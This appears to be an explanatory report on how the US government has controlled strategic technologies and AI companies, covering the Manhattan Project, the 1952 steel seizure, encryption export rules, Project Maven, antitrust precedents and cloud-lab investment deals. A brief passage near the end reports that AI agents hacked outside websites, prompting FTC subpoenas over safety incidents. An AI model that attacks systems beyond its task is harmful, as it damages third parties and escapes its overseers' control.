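The US government created an atomic industry because there was none to seize. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and used wartime contracting powers to carry it out. Most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

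Most people on the Manhattan Project worked for private contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. The government owned the plants and everything they produced. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than four-fifths of the project's spending and Los Alamos for only about 4 per cent, because producing the material cost far more than designing the bombs.

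Congress made this wartime arrangement permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies continued to operate the plants under contract. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material. The government had to compensate people whose property or patents it took.

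The 1946 act also made some information secret from the moment anyone produced it, whereas normally an official has to decide that a document is secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule covered information about atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power, unless the commission decided to release it. It applied even to a private scientist who had never seen a government document.

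Secrecy did not preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, after spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed it the design. Meanwhile, the law prevented American companies from developing nuclear power by barring them from owning reactor fuel or seeing much of the research they needed. Britain and the Soviet Union were already building nuclear power stations.

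Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Companies could now own reactors under licence, see some of the secret data and patent civilian inventions. They were still reluctant to risk bankruptcy from a single accident, so in 1957 Congress limited their total liability to $560 million per accident and promised that the government would cover $500 million of it. The government owned the fuel and leased it to companies until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

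The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland, who had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources. A federal judge blocked publication. Six months later the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

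### Steel and the limits of presidential power, 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. The companies refused to raise wages unless the government let them raise prices by more than it thought justified. Hours before the strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. As with the telephones, the existing managers stayed on and took instructions from the government.

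Wilson had acted under laws that Congress passed for the purpose, but Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that he could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to send the strikers back to work for 80 days. Truman had vetoed that act as hostile to unions, and Congress had overridden him. While drafting it, Congress had considered letting the president seize factories in labour disputes but decided against it.

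The companies sued, and they won by six votes to three on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman had tried to make law, which only Congress can do. Later judges have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which Open Casebook reproduces. Jackson divided presidential actions into three categories:

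1. **Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it combines his own authority with everything that Congress can delegate to him. Wilson's takeovers belong here.
2. **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority or where it is unclear who has it.
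3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its weakest. He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such disputes. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

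A president who seized an AI company would face the same questions. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The president can still use the act to make companies fill government orders first, which is a much narrower power than taking over a company.

### Cryptography, 1976 to 2000

Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the science of scrambling messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Other academics soon built practical systems on their idea. By the 1990s companies wanted encryption for online payments and private email. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications,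 feared it would no longer be able to read them.

Americans could use any encryption at home, but they needed a licence to export it because the State Department listed encryption software as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The government counted posting a program online as an export if foreigners could download it.

In practice, companies could easily get permission to export ordinary commercial software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher found the right one in eight days using spare computers. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days.

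In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it to give telephones strong encryption with a spare key for the authorities. Two government agencies would each hold half of the spare key, and investigators with legal permission could request both halves. The chip was voluntary, but the government hoped to create a market by buying Clipper telephones itself.

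AT&T agreed to make the telephones, but few private customers wanted one. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a telephone when the US government held spare keys to it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the right spare key, but the checksum protecting that data was only 16 bits long. A user could try fake versions until the chip accepted one, and then use strong encryption that the authorities could not unlock. By 1996 the administration had given up on the chip, though it still wanted companies to store spare keys.

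The export rules also faced a First Amendment challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held that source code was protected speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The appeals court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did, so the case left no binding appeals decision. It would also be an uncertain guide to AI, because people can read source code to learn how a program works, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers that mean little to a reader.

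The government loosened its encryption controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls, which it would use against an AI model in 2026. It let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop spare-key systems, and dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under embargo. People could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

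By then, the controls were stopping American companies from selling products that foreigners could get elsewhere. Philip Zimmermann had released a strong email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries.

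The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. Many people abroad used the weak versions of American web browsers for years, which probably made their messages easier for the NSA to read. But in 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the short keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

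Since 2024, several proposals for a government-led AI project have used the Manhattan Project as their model. Most of the conditions that made state control of atomic energy possible do not hold as well for AI.

In 1942 no company knew how to build an atomic bomb. The leading physicists worked mostly at universities, and many were refugees from Europe with strong reasons to help defeat Germany. The Army could bring them together without taking them from a competing business. The Army still needed private engineers, especially DuPont's, to turn laboratory science into working factories. A government AI project would depend even more on AI companies, because they employ most of the people who know how to train the best models.

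Secrecy and state ownership also did little economic harm in 1945, because plutonium had no civilian market. Congress changed the law once companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. AI companies already have customers throughout the economy, and a government that took one over would have to keep serving them. The telephone takeover is a better guide in that respect, and public anger over prices helped to end it within a year.

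The atomic comparison works best for physical materials. A bomb required uranium or plutonium from enormous plants, so knowing the design was not enough. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI, since only a few companies make them and governments can track large shipments. But a finished model is a file, and a thief can copy it without removing anything. Anyone can already download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Guarding chips could slow a competitor's next model but would do little to recover one that people had already copied, just as export licences could not bring back PGP.

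The government was also the only lawful customer for atomic weapons. It decided how many to make and on what terms, and it could replace a contractor and keep the operation going. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the reactors. By contrast, a frontier AI lab that turned down government work could still sell its models to other customers.

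## 2018 to 2022: military contracts and the first research on states and AI developers

In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after thousands of its employees objected to the work. Over the next three years, a small group of researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, produced the first systematic studies of how the US government might deal with AI companies.

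### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, a team meant to speed up the military's use of machine learning. One of its first tasks was to automate the analysis of drone video. Google joined as a contractor without announcing it. It supplied software based on TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning toolkit, to pick out objects in the footage for a human analyst to check. Managers told staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Staff who objected replied that the military could easily use it to help with both.

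Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, describes what happened after the press revealed Google's role in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later Pichai published AI principles. In them, Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

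In October Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited the new principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications and thought the Pentagon should hire several suppliers instead of one. The protest may therefore have mattered less here.

Maven showed that employees can limit what a state obtains from a company. No law prevented Google from selling the software, and its managers had wanted the contract. But Google needed scarce AI researchers much more than it needed a small military contract, so the threat of losing them influenced the company.

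The Pentagon got its software from other companies. Anduril, a defence start-up, began working on Maven, and the data analysis company Palantir later became the main supplier. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

Staff at other companies had less success. Amazon employees asked their company to stop supplying facial recognition to the government for immigration enforcement, and Amazon refused. Microsoft employees asked their company to end its work for the immigration authorities and withdraw from JEDI. Microsoft did neither, and won the contract in 2019.

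Google's refusal was also temporary. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and in December 2022 it chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers for the replacement. In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

### How power shifts as a technology matures

Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether disputes like Maven fit a historical pattern. Her doctoral thesis is about what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and could create great wealth and substantially affect national security.

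In her model, the state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Companies want profit, and researchers want to do research. These aims stay the same, but the actors' power to achieve them depends on research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public opinion, all of which change over time.

Leung divides a technology's life into three phases:

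1. **Emergence and promise.** Nobody knows whether the research will lead to a product, so private investors stay away. The state pays for most of it, and universities and government laboratories do the work.
2. **Commercialisation and proliferation.** Once companies can see a market, private money replaces public money and the best work moves into industry. The armed forces become interested, and the state starts to worry about foreign rivals acquiring the technology.
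3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few companies come to dominate, and their conflicts with the state get worse. A serious accident or case of misuse often brings this phase on by frightening the public and prompting new regulation.

The state can therefore no longer direct the research by paying for it, and has to buy what companies make. But it can now write laws for particular products and companies, which it could not do while the technology was still at the research stage.

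In Leung's account, AI had reached the second phase by 2013. The Pentagon's research agency had paid for much of the early work at American universities, often with few conditions. In 2017 Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.9 billion. The federal budget for 2019 included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the company totals cover all their research, but they show why the Pentagon needed companies like Google.

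Leung tested the model on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. The table gives her judgement of whether each relationship developed as the model predicts.

| Prediction as the technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state relies more on companies' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state does more to stop companies spreading it abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
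| State support matters less to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company support matters more to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state does more to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies face more public anger for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with companies over ethics | No | Yes | No |

The last two rows, which describe what happened over Maven, have the weakest historical support. Even in biotechnology, researchers and companies argued mostly about patents and openness, not military sales. Three cases from one country, all scored by the model's author, are a small test, but they gave Leung a reason to doubt that the Google protest was the start of a trend.

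She explains most of the exceptions by how each industry began and who its customers were. Aerospace started as a military technology, and its companies still depended on government contracts, so few people were surprised or angry when they sold to the Pentagon. Well-known consumer companies also had more to fear from public opinion than little-known ones. For example, Apple and Google publicly resisted government requests for user data, while less visible service providers cooperated with the National Security Agency. AI began as a civilian technology, and many of its leading companies sold to the public, so by this explanation they were unusually exposed to protest.

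### Leung's predictions for AI

Leung expected the US government to use export controls to keep AI from America's adversaries. She thought the controls would work poorly on software, as they had with cryptography, and would anger both companies and researchers. The government later used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023. In 2026 it used them to restrict access to an AI model, Claude Fable 5.

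She also predicted that AI companies would split into those willing to work with the military and those that refused. In 2019 the willing group included Anduril and traditional contractors such as Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton. The split did occur, but it did not last among the leading labs. By July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all accepted Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was already a supplier when its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon arose, and the dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models.

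Her third prediction was that AI researchers would lose influence as companies controlled more of the money and the supply of researchers grew. The evidence is mixed. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed, and he returned within days. But in April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Employees still had a lot of power when nearly all of them agreed, but such agreement is harder to reach over a military contract than over their company's survival.

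Leung's model only partly fits 2026. Conflict between companies and the state has grown, as she expected in the third phase. She also expected fewer new companies to enter the market, but the number of language-model developers has grown severalfold since 2024.

Leung deliberately based her predictions on common historical patterns, so she could not predict exceptions. She named several possible exceptions: AI companies could become richer and more powerful than any before them, rivalry with China could let the state coordinate these companies much more closely, or researchers could organise into a lasting political force.

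### When antitrust and national security conflict

A government that wanted a reluctant company's help could threaten it with an antitrust case. In a 2020 paper, *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, Cullen O'Keefe, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, looked for precedents. He was particularly concerned that such threats could force companies to abandon their stated values, such as Google's AI principles.

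He searched histories and court records for American antitrust cases in which security or foreign policy clearly influenced enforcement, and found 11 between 1916 and 2015. Some were broader episodes, such as the defence mergers of the 1990s. For each, he recorded whether the government acted against the company or held back, whether the president was involved, and whether security and competition pointed to different outcomes.

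He also recorded whether the security concern was about the same conduct as the antitrust complaint. Suppose a company that makes guns and butter wants to buy another butter maker. Officials who approve the purchase only if the company sells the army cheaper guns are using antitrust to get something unrelated to the merger.

In most cases the two concerns were connected. Before the Second World War, the American company Standard Oil had agreed with the German chemical company I.G. Farben to stay out of each other's markets. Their agreements also gave the Germans Standard's process for making a synthetic rubber. After Japan cut off America's main supply of natural rubber, the Justice Department brought an antitrust case and made the companies' American joint ventures license their rubber patents for free during the war. The agreements harmed both competition and the war effort, so the government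 did not have to choose which to protect.

It did have to choose in seven cases.

| Case, with O'Keefe's date | Argument from security or foreign policy | Which side mostly won |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific railway, 1943 | Prosecution would disrupt war production | Security |
| International oil cartel, 1952 | The companies were needed to supply allies and run Iran's oil industry | Security |
| United Fruit, 1953 | A lawsuit would weaken an American company in Guatemala | Security |
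| Uranium cartel, 1972 | Charges would anger Canada and Australia | Probably security |
| AT&T, 1974 | The military relied on a single telephone network | Competition |
| Transatlantic airlines, 1984 | The investigation was damaging relations with Britain | Security |
| Defence mergers, 2015 | The Pentagon wanted its own power to block mergers | Competition |

O'Keefe found evidence that the president had intervened in five of the seven cases. Companies usually benefited when security was part of the argument. In the oil case, President Harry Truman first ordered a criminal investigation, then reduced it to a civil case because he wanted the same companies to help resolve a crisis in Iran. The companies later obtained antitrust immunity for their work there.

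United Fruit was the only company that the government treated more harshly for an unrelated foreign-policy reason, though the original investigation had been about competition. The Justice Department had found grounds to sue the company over its banana monopoly, but officials postponed the case while Guatemala's left-wing government was seizing the company's land. After a US-backed coup removed that government in 1954, the State Department wanted to show that the US government did not work for United Fruit. The lawsuit went ahead and ended in a modest settlement.

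On this record, an AI company useful to the military can expect leniency more often than punishment. O'Keefe warns that evidence of political pressure may never have become public, so there may have been more cases of punishment than the one known.

He also found that competition had gained importance over time. Security generally won out in all four conflicts he dates before 1974, but competition won out in two of the three after that. He attributes the change partly to the Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers who argued that antitrust should address only economic harm.

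This trend rests on very few cases. In the 2015 case, the Pentagon sought new legal powers to make merger control stricter, not more lenient, and withdrew the request after the antitrust agencies objected. O'Keefe also omits the 1956 AT&T settlement, in which the Pentagon helped the company keep its manufacturing subsidiary. Including that case would strengthen the trend, but its absence shows that the list is incomplete.

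A case against the chipmaker Qualcomm was already testing the trend when O'Keefe wrote. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission won a court order against the company's patent licensing practices. The Justice Department, which also enforces antitrust law, then took Qualcomm's side and argued that the order would weaken the United States against China in 5G mobile technology. An appeals court suspended the order, partly for security reasons, and in August 2020 ruled for Qualcomm on competition grounds.

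The same argument has since returned in other mergers. PYMNTS reported that Gail Slater, as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, criticised officials for using economic threats to justify large deals. Her example was the Trump administration's defence of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of the network equipment maker Juniper. "National champions are too often national chokepoints," she said. *AI Trends For 2026*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, advises technology companies to present a "compelling narrative about national value" alongside their economic case. The trend towards purely economic decisions that O'Keefe described may therefore have stalled.

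His finding about unrelated threats has held up better. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its power as a buyer, which was faster than an antitrust case and required no proof of harm to competition.

### The survey of existing powers

Leung and O'Keefe also contributed to *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a broader review of how the US government could use existing laws to influence AI research, development and use. For each power, the paper covers its origin, legal basis and past uses, and assesses how plausibly the government could apply it to AI.

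Looking to existing law proved sensible, because the executive branch used the Defense Production Act in 2023 and export controls in 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass a law on AI.

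## 2023 to 2026: competition authorities and the deals between cloud companies and AI labs

From late 2023, competition authorities used their existing powers to examine how AI labs paid for their computing. Training a frontier model costs far more than a young company earns, so OpenAI and Anthropic took investment from the companies that rent out computing power. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, collected public reports of these investments in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to those reports, by January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, together somewhat less than Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

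Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union spent more than a year examining whether deals like these amounted to mergers, and left the partnerships in place. In 2026 antitrust law became important to the labs for a different reason, when their leaders proposed to slow down together.

### How the money goes round

Much of what a cloud company invests in a lab comes back to it as sales. FTC staff call this circular spending. An invented example shows how it works:

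1. A cloud company pays $4 billion for a fifth of a lab, which values the whole lab at $20 billion.
2. The lab has promised to spend $3 billion of this on the investor's cloud. It keeps $1 billion for salaries and everything else.
3. The cloud company records $3 billion in sales. Supplying the computing costs it, say, $2 billion.
4. The investor has paid out $6 billion in all and received $3 billion, so its fifth of the lab has really cost it $3 billion.
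5. If new investors later value the lab at $60 billion, the stake is worth up to $12 billion. The lab can use the new money to sign a larger computing contract.

The lab gets computers it needs, and the cloud company takes less risk than the headline suggests. One cloud company in the FTC's study noted internally that if its partner lab failed, it could resell the computing capacity or keep it for its own use. But a competing cloud company cannot win the $3 billion by offering a lower price, because the lab has already promised to spend it elsewhere.

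Anthropic initially committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in it by then, and at least $4 billion with Amazon. Both commitments have since grown many times over. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked. The first reason in one list of reasons for a partnership was the large cloud commitment.

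### What else the cloud companies received

The FTC's staff could see private contracts because the commission had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over information in January 2024. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC withheld many of the details from the published report, so readers often cannot tell which company agreed to what.

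Some terms limited where a lab could do business. OpenAI had named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. At least one lab had to offer models on its partner's cloud that were as good as those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first.

Other terms let the investors learn from their partners. Several could use their partner's models or research, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what computing equipment AI would need. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people and computers to continue the work alone.

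The documents give mixed evidence on whether the partnerships reduced competition. Executives at one cloud company agreed there was no point in "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab, which suggests that the partnership removed a possible competitor. Another company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough, so the deal may have helped it become a competitor later.

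FTC staff listed risks to watch: other labs might find it harder to get chips and engineers, partners might find it harder to switch clouds, and investors might use confidential information to build competing products. The staff did not say whether any of the deals were illegal. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said the deals could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they needed.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who replaced Khan as chair three days later, supported the report only in part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) described AI as a possible driver of innovation and economic growth. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs still expected the new administration to look closely at the AI sector, because Trump and the Republican commissioners had all called for tougher enforcement against large technology companies.

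### When a stake counts as a merger

Buying all of a company is plainly a merger, but buying a minority stake may give the buyer no say over the company's decisions. Each jurisdiction sets a different threshold for treating a minority purchase as a merger.

- **The European Union** reviews a deal as a merger only if the buyer gains lasting control, meaning decisive influence over the other company.
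- **Britain** recognises three levels of control. A company with material influence can affect another's policy, one with de facto control decides it in practice, and one with a controlling interest normally has most of the votes. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.
- **The United States** does not require control. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits buying any part of a company's shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially.

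The US government has challenged a supplier's minority stake in its customer before. DuPont bought about 23 per cent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and sold it paint and fabrics for its cars. The government sued some 30 years after the purchase, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake was illegal because it gave DuPont an advantage over other suppliers.

The cloud partnerships appear similar, since Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, a large customer. But American authorities would have to prove harm in a market where dozens of developers compete and prices have fallen quickly. They may also learn of a deal late. Companies must notify the government before large acquisitions of voting shares, but Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

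### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Some companies obtained most of what they wanted from a start-up without buying any of it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and most of its roughly 70 employees. One of those founders, Mustafa Suleyman, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

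In the United States, a company normally has to notify the government if it buys another company's assets for more than a set amount ($119.5 million in 2024). An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but Microsoft's licence was not exclusive, and employees are free to change jobs. The FTC reportedly began investigating whether Microsoft had arranged the deal this way to avoid review.

Other companies made similar deals, and the payments grew. The amounts below come from company statements and press reports.

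| Buyer and start-up | Date | Payment | What the buyer obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Most of the staff and a licence |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The founders, some researchers and a licence |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | A 49 per cent stake and the chief executive |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, some researchers and a licence |
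| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The chief executive, other staff and a licence |

These deals can be good for a struggling start-up's investors, who get paid quickly, but worse for employees who stay behind. They also remove an independent competitor without the waiting period that a merger would require. In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC would look into whether companies were using such deals to escape merger review.

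### How the merger inquiries ended

British officials did most to test where the line lay.

| Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Microsoft and the French lab Mistral | May 2024: no material influence, so not a merger |
| Britain | Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but no serious threat to competition |
| Britain | Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: Anthropic's British business was too small for a review |
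| Britain | Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no material influence, so not a merger |
| Britain | Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: material influence, but no new step up in control |
| European Union | Microsoft and OpenAI | 2024: no lasting control, so not a merger |
| European Union | Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but outside the Commission's jurisdiction |
| Germany | Microsoft and Inflection | November 2024: a merger, but Inflection had too little German business |

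The Inflection decisions set a useful precedent in Europe that hiring a lab's staff can count as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that a team of employees and their know-how, together with a licence, could amount to a business that Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal because few people in Britain used Pi, Inflection's chatbot, so an authority might object to a similar deal with a more successful lab.

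The European Commission reached the same view of the deal but could not act on it. Inflection earned too little for an ordinary EU review, so seven member states had asked the Commission to examine the deal. The EU's highest court then ruled, in a dispute about a cancer-testing company, that states could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. The Commission dropped the Inflection case two weeks later.

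The OpenAI case took much longer. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* began with a request for comments in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that some people thought Microsoft had helped bring him back. The CMA read large volumes of internal documents and closed the case 15 months after the request for comments.

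The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, which was too long ago to review, and had not since gained de facto control. Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, stressed that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

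The competition inquiries may have changed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while authorities were investigating. In January 2025 it stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of new computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal, at least partly because OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft could supply. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right too. It received about 27 per cent of the new company and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

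The European Commission had meanwhile shifted its attention from whether investors controlled AI labs to whether companies' behavior harmed competition. In June 2024 it said it was asking Microsoft whether exclusive terms in the OpenAI deal harmed competitors, which they could do regardless of the size of Microsoft's stake. In December 2025 it opened a case against Meta for keeping competing AI assistants off WhatsApp.

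In June 2024, the US Justice Department and the FTC agreed that the Justice Department would lead antitrust investigations of Nvidia and the FTC would lead those of Microsoft and OpenAI. Later that year, the FTC also opened a wider investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses, which it continued under Chairman Andrew Ferguson.

### The Google search remedy

The American court order with the clearest effect on AI came from the Justice Department's 2020 lawsuit against Google over its search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected a monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple billions of dollars to make Google the default search engine on their devices.

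The department at first wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale of Google's stake would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and would weaken a competitor to Google. In March 2025 the department dropped its demand that Google sell the AI stakes and asked instead for notice of future AI investments.

Mehta decided the remedy in September 2025 and let Google keep Chrome. The order has three main consequences for AI:

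- Google cannot sign exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, just as it cannot for its search engine. It may still pay for non-exclusive placement.
- Google must give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search engine. AI companies that offer search can apply.
- Google must also sell these competitors search results for a limited time while they build their own systems.

Mehta later limited Google's default contracts to one year so that competitors could bid regularly. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He was cautious about stronger measures because companies such as OpenAI had more money and better technology for challenging Google than any search company had in years. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

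The order prevents Google from using one dominant product to make another dominant. It does not cover Google's chips, data centres or stake in Anthropic.

### The companies' defence and the private suits

Microsoft and its competitors say that partnerships create competition. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI probably could not have challenged Google, which had its own data centres and many of the best researchers. Anthropic, which now makes some of the strongest models, took money from two cloud companies instead of depending on one. Microsoft became the third in November 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

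The record so far mostly supports this defence. But the same deal gave Microsoft stakes in two competing labs, and it added another arrangement in which a cloud company invests in a lab that then spends money on its cloud services. A new lab that wants to follow Anthropic will have to get computing power from companies that already own part of its competitors.

Private plaintiffs have sued over some of the questions that authorities left open. In August 2025 Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, arguing that building ChatGPT into the iPhone had shut out other chatbots. A judge let the case proceed. In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California, alleging that its exclusive cloud contract had kept OpenAI short of computing power and raised the price of ChatGPT. The subscribers are in effect arguing that circular spending harms consumers, which no authority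 has tried to prove in court.

The FTC's newest investigation of the labs is about safety. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside websites. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. According to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for records of safety incidents.

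### Whether rival labs may agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow the development of more capable models and put more effort into safety. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Altman, Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

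A lab that slows down alone will probably lose customers to labs that do not, and within months it may no longer have a leading model. An agreement that made every lab wait would solve that problem. But section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and these companies compete mainly by offering better models.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harms to competition against the benefits to it, and safety does not fit easily into either category.

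The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a group of engineers could not decide for itself that competition was unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

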